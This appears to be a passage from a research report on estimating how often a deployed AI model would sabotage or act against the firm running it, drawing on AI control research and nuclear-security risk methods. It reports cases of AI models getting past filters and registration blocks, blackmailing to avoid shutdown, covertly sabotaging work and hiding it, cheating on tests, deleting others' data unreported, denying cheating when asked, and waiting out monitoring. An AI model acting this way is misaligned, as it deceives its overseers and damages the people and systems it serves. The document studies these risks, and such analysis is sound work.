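Effort is harder to translate from human attackers to models, because a model gives up no free time and can keep trying for as long as the firm pays for the computing. Mythos 5 kept trying when it met obstacles to registering with PyPI. It needed an email address, and a phone number to get the address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy the number, and when that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

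Blocking a model's attack may lower the probability of further action much more for some models than for others. Anthropic tested whether an automatic filter, which checks each action before it runs, would have stopped the attacks. In a limited number of re-runs, Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target once the filter had blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, though its changes were simple and Anthropic thinks the filter would eventually have stopped it.

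### Whether deterrence means anything for a model

For a model, the closest equivalents to dismissal or arrest are retraining, loss of access and shutdown, and it is not clear that these penalties would deter it. The threat of a penalty could even give the model a motive to act against its operator. In earlier experiments that Lynch and colleagues describe, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

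Researchers can test whether a model tries to act against its operator less often when it has reason to expect detection or a penalty. An analyst can use that result without deciding whether the model can feel fear.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The mildest did not mention cheating, another told the model to solve the exercise legitimately, and the harshest listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the mildest instructions to 8.5% under the harshest. The harshest instructions also made the rules clearer, so the threat of failure may not have caused the drop. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. The cheating that remained also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

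Catching one copy of a model may not deter the others in the way employers hope catching one employee will. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a similar question, with 20,111 agents running on six models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions, some of which cheated to pass an automated check. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% of agents still cheated. Seeing the method seems to have encouraged the agents more than the rejection discouraged them, so the firm would do well to keep blocked attempts out of any record that other copies read.

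The risk of being caught can also lead a model to act covertly rather than hold back. In the run with the zeroed file, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that openly cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, and concluded: "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." Monitoring that catches only open resistance could lead to more covert interference.

Gemini confessed when the project lead asked specific questions about undisclosed changes. Such questions take little effort, so the firm could ask them at every release, but it should not rely on them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

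If monitoring deters a model, the firm is more secure but learns less from its records about how the model would act unmonitored. A model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may act differently when monitoring fails, and months of good conduct under observation would not reveal this beforehand.

### Rates in staged tests

The test closest to the firm's situation is the reward hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. The benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished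 without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and the four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too wide to be chance, so a buyer's choice of model probably changes the probability of action considerably.

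Cheating is much milder than sabotage, and a model that cheats might never commit sabotage, but Anthropic has some evidence that the two are connected. It built a simplified simulation of a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight production models it tested attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

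Other tests cover more serious misconduct. In 2025, Anthropic put models in invented situations where they could blackmail someone or leak sensitive information to competitors. Models often did so against direct orders. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says it has since removed the blackmail behaviour entirely from its newer models. Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, more cautiously report "substantial progress" on the original tests.

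Models still fail in new scenarios. Lynch and colleagues ran their laboratory scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team each time.

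Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but its absence from all 20 is only weak evidence that a model won't do it. A model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trying it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a model's low score may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour in it.

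Anthropic also restaged the Mythos 5 incident, in an exercise that had no permitted solution. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects a fixed test to give lower rates.

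### Rates in real use

Records of model misbehaviour outside staged tests rarely include a usable count of the tasks the models performed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts misbehaviour into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. These cases can help the firm write loss scenarios, but an analyst can't calculate a rate from them without the total number of tasks.

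Some cases are also hard to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while it was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny notes that the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. An analyst could reasonably count the tip as an attempt at harm or as an error under vague instructions.

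Even when incidents can be counted against a known total, the estimated rate can depend heavily on which total is used. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for incidents like the one with Mythos 5 and found three. It later found a fourth in a set that the search had missed, then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The smaller group contains the kind of exercise that led to the incidents and the larger one includes a great deal of unrelated work, but neither resembles a year of database maintenance at the invented firm.

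How often a model takes unsanctioned actions depends heavily on the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). By contrast, the model's makers found only a handful of comparable incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts.

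Continuous monitoring provides figures closer to what the firm needs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates per completion (one response from the model). Monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. If each of the firm's 3 million tasks took a single completion, there would be fewer than 300 such attempts and fewer than six dishonest acts a year. Real tasks usually take many completions, so the number per task could be higher. The figures also include only what the monitoring caught.

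Public reports give a count of incidents but not a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions those users had or how many incidents went unreported.

Developers mostly give their overall assessments in words, not numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later report, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low, though higher than before. One reader could take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another could take it to mean one in a million, and their estimates of the firm's expected loss would differ a thousandfold.

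### From a test result to a yearly frequency

Suppose the firm simply multiplied Gray Swan's rates by its own workload. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it would expect 24,000 attempts a year, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly 1.9 million. These numbers make no sense as forecasts, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat, and most of the firm's tasks may offer none. The calculation needs another factor:

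attempts a year = times a year that a tempting situation arises × share of those times that the model acts

The firm would work this out for each kind of situation and add up the results. A staged test estimates only the second factor. If one task in 10,000 offers a temptation like Gray Swan's, the firm faces 300 such situations a year. The same two models would cheat in about 2 and 188 of them. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but the firm could replace it with an estimate from a sample of its own tasks.

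The analyst also has to use a loss figure that fits the kind of act being counted. Most of those 2 or 188 acts would be minor shortcuts, such as weakening a test or deleting a file, so multiplying them all by the $5 million cost of deliberate sabotage would overstate the expected loss.

Tests can also underestimate how often a model acts harmfully if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but acts harmfully in 2% of the tests it mistakes for real work. The testers would see harm in 0.2% of runs, when the rate in real work would be 2%. Running the same tests more times would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

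Tests can understate or overstate the risk that a model would act against its operator. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which suggests that tests understate the risk. In the 2026 restaging, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only when they stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the test may overstate how often they would do harm in the real world.

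Lynch and colleagues found no clear sign that models commit sabotage more or less often when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It committed secret sabotage in seven of those 12, and in four of the eight runs in which it didn't mention this. These samples are too small to rule out an effect, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

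The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to dismiss harm in a supposed simulation. That model also said repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The invented firm would therefore want to know how often its model mistakes production for a test, because a model that is harmless when it knows systems are real could still damage them when it thinks they are simulated.

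### What a clean year shows

Because outside evidence is so hard to convert, the firm might prefer to rely on its own experience. Suppose the true rate is one attempt per 10 million tasks. At 3 million tasks a year, that is 0.3 attempts a year. If vulnerability stays at 0.4 and each loss costs $5 million, the expected loss is $600,000 a year, or 15 times the figure for the human engineers.

With an average of 0.3 attempts a year, about 74% of years contain none, so the firm would probably not notice anything. After a year without attempts, the firm can calculate the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with its record. If each task has the same small probability p of an attempt, independently of the others, the chance of n tasks without an attempt is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

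If the model completes 3 million tasks in a year without an attempt, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one attempt per million tasks. But that upper bound still allows three attempts a year, with an expected loss of $6 million. To lower the bound to one per 10 million, the firm would need 30 million tasks without an attempt, which would take ten years. By then it would almost certainly have replaced the model and had to restart the count.

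To calculate an expected loss, the firm needs something closer to a best guess than the bound. Bayesian statistics can produce such an estimate by combining the record with a prior, a set of probabilities that the analyst assigns beforehand. But the record contains so little data that the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After a year with no recorded attempts, two common priors meant to represent knowing nothing in advance give estimates of about 0.5 and 1 attempts a year. An analyst who initially thought attempts were extremely rare would get a much lower number.

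The rule of three also assumes that the firm notices every attempt. If it notices only half, the upper bound doubles to six attempts a year. Even a company that looks carefully can miss an attempt. Haiku sent its false tip on July 18, and Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, so a check in August would have found nothing wrong.

### A model that waits

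Assuming that every task carries the same chance of an attempt is reasonable for a model that misbehaves at random or under certain kinds of pressure, but not for a misaligned model that waits until an attempt is likely to succeed. For that case, the firm would do better to ask how a year without incidents changes the probability that the model is misaligned.

Suppose the firm starts with a 5% chance that its model is misaligned, and assumes that an aligned model would always have a clean record. Suppose also that a misaligned model would have shown its misconduct during the year with a probability of 90%, leaving a 10% chance of a clean record. Bayes' rule then gives:

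chance of misalignment after a clean year = (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.5%

The clean year cuts the probability that the model is misaligned to about a tenth of what it was. But suppose a misaligned model would have waited to act. Its chance of a clean record would then be 100%, the same as an aligned model's, so the probability would stay at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 5%. More clean years would not change this if a misaligned model would keep waiting.

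The cases in between depend on how likely the misconduct was to be discovered. The following figures are based on the assumption that this chance is the same each year.

| Chance that a misaligned model shows misconduct in a year | Chance of misalignment after one clean year | After three clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

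If a misaligned model would make one attempt in the coming year, a 5% chance of misalignment means an average of 0.05 attempts and an expected loss of $100,000. At 0.5%, the expected loss is about $10,000. The firm's budget for defences could differ tenfold depending on whether the model is the kind that waits before acting against it, and the firm can't tell this from the model's clean record.

The starting figure of 5% is invented, because the firm has no past population of similar models from which to calculate one. Some people would start at 0.1% and others at 50%. With ordinary risks, such estimates tend to converge as records accumulate, but they won't if the model would wait before acting against its operator.

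The usual way of entering a frequency in a FAIR analysis also works poorly in this case. The Open Group's 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the true value lies above it. An analyst who gives misalignment a 5% chance, and expects no attempts from an aligned model, could therefore enter a range from zero to zero, which would leave out the entire risk. A better simulation would first draw whether the model is misaligned, then draw the number of attempts from a range that applies to that case. The result of the first draw should hold for as long as the firm keeps the model, because a misaligned model stays misaligned from one year to the next.

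### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Several methods can be used to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it to happen in normal work. The simplest is to focus testing on the situations where an attempt is most likely. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the firm's model an unusual chance to do damage unobserved. The firm stages 20,000 such tasks, and the model attempts sabotage in 20 of them, or one in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives one attempt per 10 million tasks. Ordinary testing would need about 200 million tasks to produce the same 20 attempts.

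The saving depends on choosing the right situations, because the estimate leaves out attempts in any other kind of task. The staged tasks must also look real to the model. Basing them on the firm's own past work, with the original file names and clutter left in, would probably help.

Somebody then has to recognise the attempts, and both human reviewers and AI judges miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in coding tasks, designed so that a program can detect whether the model took them. The firm could do something similar by leaving a password that the model doesn't need for its task where the model will find it, and recording any use. That gives a reliable count of misconduct involving the traps the firm thought of, but not of other kinds.

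Near misses are also evidence. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model realised that it was attacking real systems and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs. From the original log alone, the model would have seemed to correct itself, but the re-runs suggested that its restraint had been partly luck. A firm could re-run each of its own worrying transcripts a hundred times in a copy of production to estimate roughly how often the model would act harmfully.

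A more mathematical method uses the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next piece of text. A tester with access to them can work out how likely a particular harmful command is, even if it would appear only once in a billion tries. The tester does this for many tasks and looks at how the highest probability grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the highest is one in a billion among 100 tasks, one in 100 million among 1,000, and one in 10 million among 10,000. If the pattern holds, the riskiest of the firm's 3 million yearly tasks would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing the command. Engineers extrapolate similarly when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements.

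This method is hard to apply in practice because the tester has to specify the harmful command in advance, whereas a capable model could do the same damage in many ways. Sabotage may also take dozens of steps, each depending on what happened before. The pattern also might not hold. If the model acts only on a certain date or after seeing a certain phrase, the probabilities in all the test tasks could be close to zero and not indicate what the model would do once triggered.

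For a model that waits, measuring how good the firm's checks are may be more useful. The 90% in the Bayesian calculation is the chance that the firm would have noticed misconduct. The firm could estimate it by training a copy of the model to misbehave and seeing how often staff catch the copy. If the copy is also trained to wait, the exercise shows whether staff can detect it while its record is still clean. The result applies to the real model only if any misalignment it has resembles the trained kind.

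Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that its stated reasons are not its real ones. Anthropic tried this on the Mythos 5 transcript and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Such evidence might justify moving the 5% up or down a little, but it would not give the firm a number of attempts per year. This is one reason AI control researchers start by assuming that the model will act against its operator.

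## How AI control research avoids estimating intent

AI control research aims to keep outcomes safe even if the deployed model is trying to cause harm. Researchers do not need to know how likely a model is to be hostile, because they assume that it is and ask whether it could cause a loss. In FAIR's terms, they set the probability of action to one, as analysts already do for a tornado, and estimate only what happens after the model acts.

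The probability of one applies to the model as a whole. Applying it to every contact would give the invented firm 3 million attempts a year, which nobody expects. A hostile model is a misaligned model that would try to cause the scenario's loss at some point during the year, whenever it judged best. The analyst then estimates the chance that it would succeed. That chance, or the chance multiplied by the cost of a success, is the conditional risk, which is the risk assuming that the attacker exists and acts.

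The risk conditional on an attempt is far easier to test than intent. The firm would need ten years of clean records to show that attempts are rarer than one per 10 million tasks, but it can start testing its defences immediately by staging repeated attempts in a copy of production.

### The same assumption at nuclear sites

Security analysts at nuclear sites have worked with this problem for half a century. Norm Rasmussen, who led the study that founded modern risk assessment for reactor accidents, said in 1976 that he did not believe the same procedures could quantify security risks. Osborn and Groth, in *Special issue on Nuclear Physical Security Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, explain that those early methods required random, independent events. How well a plant has prepared for a burst pipe doesn't affect whether the pipe bursts, but an attacker studies the plant's weaknesses before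 deciding whether to attack.

Sandia National Laboratories, which develops security systems for the US Department of Energy, nevertheless uses an equation much like FAIR's. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, write it as:

R = P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − P<sub>E</sub>) × C

Here P<sub>A</sub> is the likelihood of an attack, P<sub>E</sub> is the probability that the security system defeats it, and C is the consequence. The middle term corresponds to FAIR's vulnerability. To rate P<sub>A</sub>, Biringer and Danneels ask whether the attacker is present, whether it has the capability, whether it has shown an intention or a history of such acts, and whether it is preparing to attack this particular site. The answers give only a relative rating, for ranking threats. An analyst at the invented firm could answer yes to the first two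 questions about its model but would not know how to answer the one about intention.

Analysts at nuclear plants have often not estimated the probability of attack. In *Sabotage at Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1999 Sandia paper, Purvis wrote that this probability was "now assumed to be 1.0 in every case" and suggested that future guidance might include a way to estimate it. With P<sub>A</sub> set to one, the equation reduces to (1 − P<sub>E</sub>) × C, which is conditional risk.

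The analyst still has to specify which attack the site should withstand. US nuclear plants use a design basis threat, a fixed description of the attackers, including their number, weapons and tactics. If the description is wrong, the conditional risk is wrong too. The second edition of a standard textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2007), revisited the attacks of 11 September 2001. The book's approach suited rare and terrible events like these, but the first edition had not covered them because nobody involved had imagined such an attack on civilian targets.

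A recent pilot study shows how the calculation works. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, describe a computer model of the Monticello plant in Minnesota. The plant's owner supplied the attack scenarios and the guards' plan, and a contractor simulated each scenario 250 times, or until the result was statistically firm. The guards won a run if the attackers failed to complete their objective. The study left out both the likelihood of an attack and its consequences. It turned the wins into a score with this formula:

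P<sub>E</sub> ≈ (wins / tests) × (1 − 1 / (2√tests))

The second bracket lowers the score to allow for chance. Winning all 250 of 250 runs gives a score of only 96.8%, or a conditional probability of loss of 3.2%. To show a conditional probability of 1% by this formula, the invented firm's defences would have to stop 2,500 staged attempts without a failure. The rule of three, which the firm used for its clean year, would require 300. A firm that can automate its tests could run either number.

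### Why the probability of attack is so hard to estimate

Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, lists what an analyst would have to judge to estimate the probability of an attack at a nuclear site. Some person or group must exist during the period and want the outcome. They must find a workable route, obtain the tools and information, and accept the cost and the risk of failure. They must also prefer this target to every other opportunity they know of. A political event or a new weapon could suddenly change any of these judgements. Durán, Wyss and colleagues write in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security* that the uncertainty can span several orders of magnitude for extreme but very rare attacks.

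Part of this uncertainty disappears when the attacker is a deployed model, because the firm knows that the model exists and what access it has. Terrorists may move on to an easier plant when one site hires more guards, which Wyss calls threat shifting, but a model inside the firm has no other site to choose. Whether the model is hostile probably depends more on its training than on world events, although Martin and Mercer think that a trustworthy model could turn harmful after deployment. The firm still does not know the model's intent, and here it is worse off than a nuclear site, which can ask the police and intelligence services whether anyone is planning an attack. Wyss considers the probability of attack meaningful and useful for short-term decisions, and objects mainly to basing long-term decisions on it.

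### Conditional risk and total risk

The two kinds of risk fit together in a short identity:

P(loss) = P(hostile) × P(loss given hostile)

The right-hand side should also have a second term for losses that a model causes without being hostile. The firm counts those losses in its separate scenario for mistakes, so the second term is zero for deliberate sabotage. The identity holds by the definition of conditional probability, so unlike FAIR's multiplication of attempts by vulnerability, it does not require the two factors to be independent.

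Suppose the invented firm has strengthened its defences, so that a hostile model would have a 1% chance of causing the $5 million loss this year. That 1% and the values for the chance that the model is hostile are invented.

| Chance that the model is hostile | Chance of loss if it is hostile | Total chance of loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | $500 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% | $2,500 |
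| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | $25,000 |

The total risk rises fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the conditional risk stays at 1%. Two managers who disagree about whether the model is hostile can still agree on the conditional risk, and they can run a test to settle any dispute about it.

Since P(hostile) cannot exceed one, the total risk cannot exceed the conditional risk. Intent is therefore unimportant when the conditional risk is very low, but it still matters when that risk is high. For example, if the firm's defences were no better against the model than against its engineers, a hostile model that made one attempt would have a 40% chance of success, and the firm would be relying almost entirely on the model not being hostile.

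### What each number can decide

Conditional risk is suited to judging whether defences are good enough. Pickrell and colleagues propose that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a minimum score against the design basis threat. At present a plant may not weaken its security plan, so any voluntary improvement becomes a permanent duty, and managers hesitate to make one. Under the proposal, a plant could drop a costly measure as long as its score stayed above the minimum.

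However, choosing the minimum tends to require an assumption about how likely the model is to be hostile. Suppose the invented firm will tolerate a 0.1% chance of the loss each year. A conditional risk of 1% is adequate if the chance that the model is hostile is no more than 10%. If the firm makes no assumption about hostility, it needs a conditional risk of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter.

The conditional figure can also rank some defences. If two security controls cost the same and protect against the same hostile model, the one that lowers conditional risk further is the better buy, however likely hostility is. But the firm cannot use the figure to choose between guarding against the model and replacing its old firewall, because the loss from the firewall is an expected loss, while the loss from the model is calculated assuming it is hostile. Senior managers need the total risk to balance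 a protection system's effectiveness against the available resources, as Garcia writes they must.

Suppose the improvements that took the firm from 40% to 1% cost $200,000 a year. If the model is hostile, they prevent an expected loss of 39% of $5 million, or $1.95 million. They are therefore worth $19,500 a year if the probability of hostility is 1%, and $975,000 if it is 50%. The firm can decide without an exact probability, because the improvements pay for themselves if the chance of hostility is above roughly 10% ($200,000 divided by $1.95 million). Many people who could not defend any single estimate would be willing to say whether the chance is above or below 10%. If the loss were $500 million, the break-even point would be about 0.1%, and far fewer people would feel sure that the chance was below that.

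A firm that looks only at conditional risk will also overlook some good options. Durán and colleagues warn that analysts who concentrate on the attack itself tend to consider only defences that make the attacker's steps less likely to succeed. They may miss ways to limit the consequences, such as redundancy, or to deny the attacker information it needs for planning. The invented firm would most obviously overlook the choice of model. Switching to a model that is half as likely to be hostile halves the total risk without changing the conditional risk.

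Durán and colleagues at Sandia replace likelihood with the difficulty of carrying out an attack, which changes more slowly than an adversary's intentions. They plot each attack's difficulty against its consequences, and managers then work on the attacks that are both easy and damaging. Making a moderately hard attack harder achieves little while an adversary can still use an easier one with worse consequences. The method ranks attacks but does not estimate losses in money, so it would not tell the firm's finance director how much to spend.

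### Possibility and probability

The Open Group generally objects to worst-case reasoning because an analyst who reports only the worst case leaves out probability. An event is either possible or not, so executives cannot set priorities from a list of possible events. The invented firm would have this problem if it applied the AI control assumption to everyone. Any of its 200 engineers could be a saboteur, and so could its cleaners. If the firm treated them all as certain to attack, every scenario would look urgent and it would have no way to divide its budget.

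The objection is weaker than it looks against conditional risk, which fixes one factor and leaves the others as probabilities. A 1% chance of success is still a probability, not a mere possibility. The Open Group mostly criticizes analysts who assume the most capable attacker, whereas the AI control assumption is about whether the attacker acts. The objection does apply to anyone who forgets the condition. A reader who mistakes the firm's 1% for the unconditional chance of a loss overstates the risk twofold if the probability of hostility is 50%, and a hundredfold if it is 1%.

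Defenders of the assumption can also say that the firm treats engineers differently because other companies' records give at least a rough rate for human sabotage, while no such base rate exists for hostile models. Misconduct observed in tests does not supply one, and neither does a year without incidents if the model may be waiting to act. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring the risk of losing control of AI. They think analysts may have to ask experts for estimates instead, but say that researchers have hardly explored how well this works for the most advanced AI.

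The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016), however, found that experts could estimate the likelihood of terrorist attacks on nuclear plants and describe how attackers would adapt. Wyss agrees that experts' beliefs can always be expressed as a number, but he doubts that the number helps, since a wide enough range can obscure a decision that was otherwise clear. For the invented firm, expert estimates between 1% and 50% would be useless for setting an exact budget, but quite useful if the break-even point were 0.1%, because the whole range lies above it.

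Leaving likelihood out altogether is also difficult. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, set aside models' capabilities and tendencies because researchers understand too little about how these lead to loss of control. They advise organisations to manage what they can decide: where a model is deployed, what it can access and what it may do without approval. They give no numerical estimate of risk, but in arguing for preparation they still judge it highly unlikely that society will avoid such a threat for ever.

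### Verdicts in developers' risk reports

Anthropic has had to make this kind of judgement about its own models, and has published its conclusions in words, not numbers. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible", much as Bowman and colleagues had the year before. Both assessments cover the total risk that a model's own actions contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

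The supporting arguments address both factors in the identity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, begins its case on sabotage with prior expectations, including experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. It then assesses the current model's alignment, which is evidence about whether the model is hostile. The report on Opus 4.6 also covers monitoring of the company's coding tool and the security of the model's weights, which bear on what a hostile model could achieve.

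A single phrase for the total risk, such as "very low", doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" meant 0.01%. A developer could reach that figure with a 1% chance that the model is hostile and defences that fail 1% of the time, or with a 0.01% chance that it is hostile and no working defences. In the second case the estimate depends entirely on the alignment assessment, and if that assessment understated the chance of hostility a hundredfold, the total risk would be 1%.

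METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with its conclusion, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A misaligned model that was waiting to act could also go weeks without causing an incident, so METR's extra confidence depends partly on assuming that a misaligned model would not wait.

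In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The document that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 puts this risk at "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four ratings rose, including this one, and that neither went above "low". The incidents could have affected either factor, because the attacks are evidence about how the models behave and the internet connection left open by mistake is evidence about the defences. The new rating does not show how much weight Anthropic gave to each.

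Numbers would make this visible but could imply false precision, a worry Ziosi and colleagues share with Touzet and colleagues. Ziosi and colleagues also find little specific guidance on how to present such estimates. A developer could publish a tested figure for conditional risk next to a wide range for the probability of hostility, and let readers multiply the two. The invented firm could start its own model from that range. It would have to replace the conditional figure, which would describe the developer's defences and a catastrophe, with one for its own defences and a $5 million loss.

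## How to measure the capability of a model as attacker

Whether a hostile model could cause the invented firm's loss depends partly on how good the model is at attacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, is the fullest attempt so far to estimate cyber losses from measurements of AI capability. It presents nine risk models, each covering one kind of attack. In all nine, the attacker is a person or group that uses AI, so the method needs several changes before it fits an AI that is itself the attacker.

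### From a test score to a loss

Murray and colleagues chose their scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or unlikely to gain from AI. They graded attackers by operational capacity (OC), a scale from the research organisation RAND. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses the same scale and adds a rough count of the attackers at each grade, from a small survey.

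| Grade | People | Time and budget | Example | Estimated number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months, $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | A hundred specialists | A year, $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
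| OC5 | A thousand specialists | Years, $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The nine scenarios run from an OC1 amateur who diverts invoice payments to an OC5 state that steals secrets. For each one, the calculation is:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first two factors multiply to FAIR's threat event frequency, and the last is its loss magnitude. The third is vulnerability, but Murray and colleagues do not compare a capability with a resistance to get it. They split the attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. An attack succeeds only if every stage in the scenario succeeds:

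P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(stage n given stage n − 1)

Each scenario starts from a baseline without AI, which the researchers estimated from incident data and an expert reviewed. To link what an AI can do in a test to what it would do for an attacker, they picked two of more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws.

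Cybersecurity experts estimated what each factor would be if the attackers had an AI able to solve every task up to a given difficulty. For example, they might be asked how likely an OC3 gang with that AI would be to gain administrator rights on a small company's network. Nine of the 43 experts whom SaferAI approached took part. They covered a single scenario, in which an OC3 gang attacks a small business with ransomware. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a stated confidence in that range. The experts did this twice, with a discussion in between.

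That method was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios. For those, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates while role-playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

The researchers put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark scores sit at the top and the factors depend on them. A Monte Carlo simulation then works through the network:

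1. Fix the benchmark scores, for example at the level of the best current AI.
2. Pick one expert at random.
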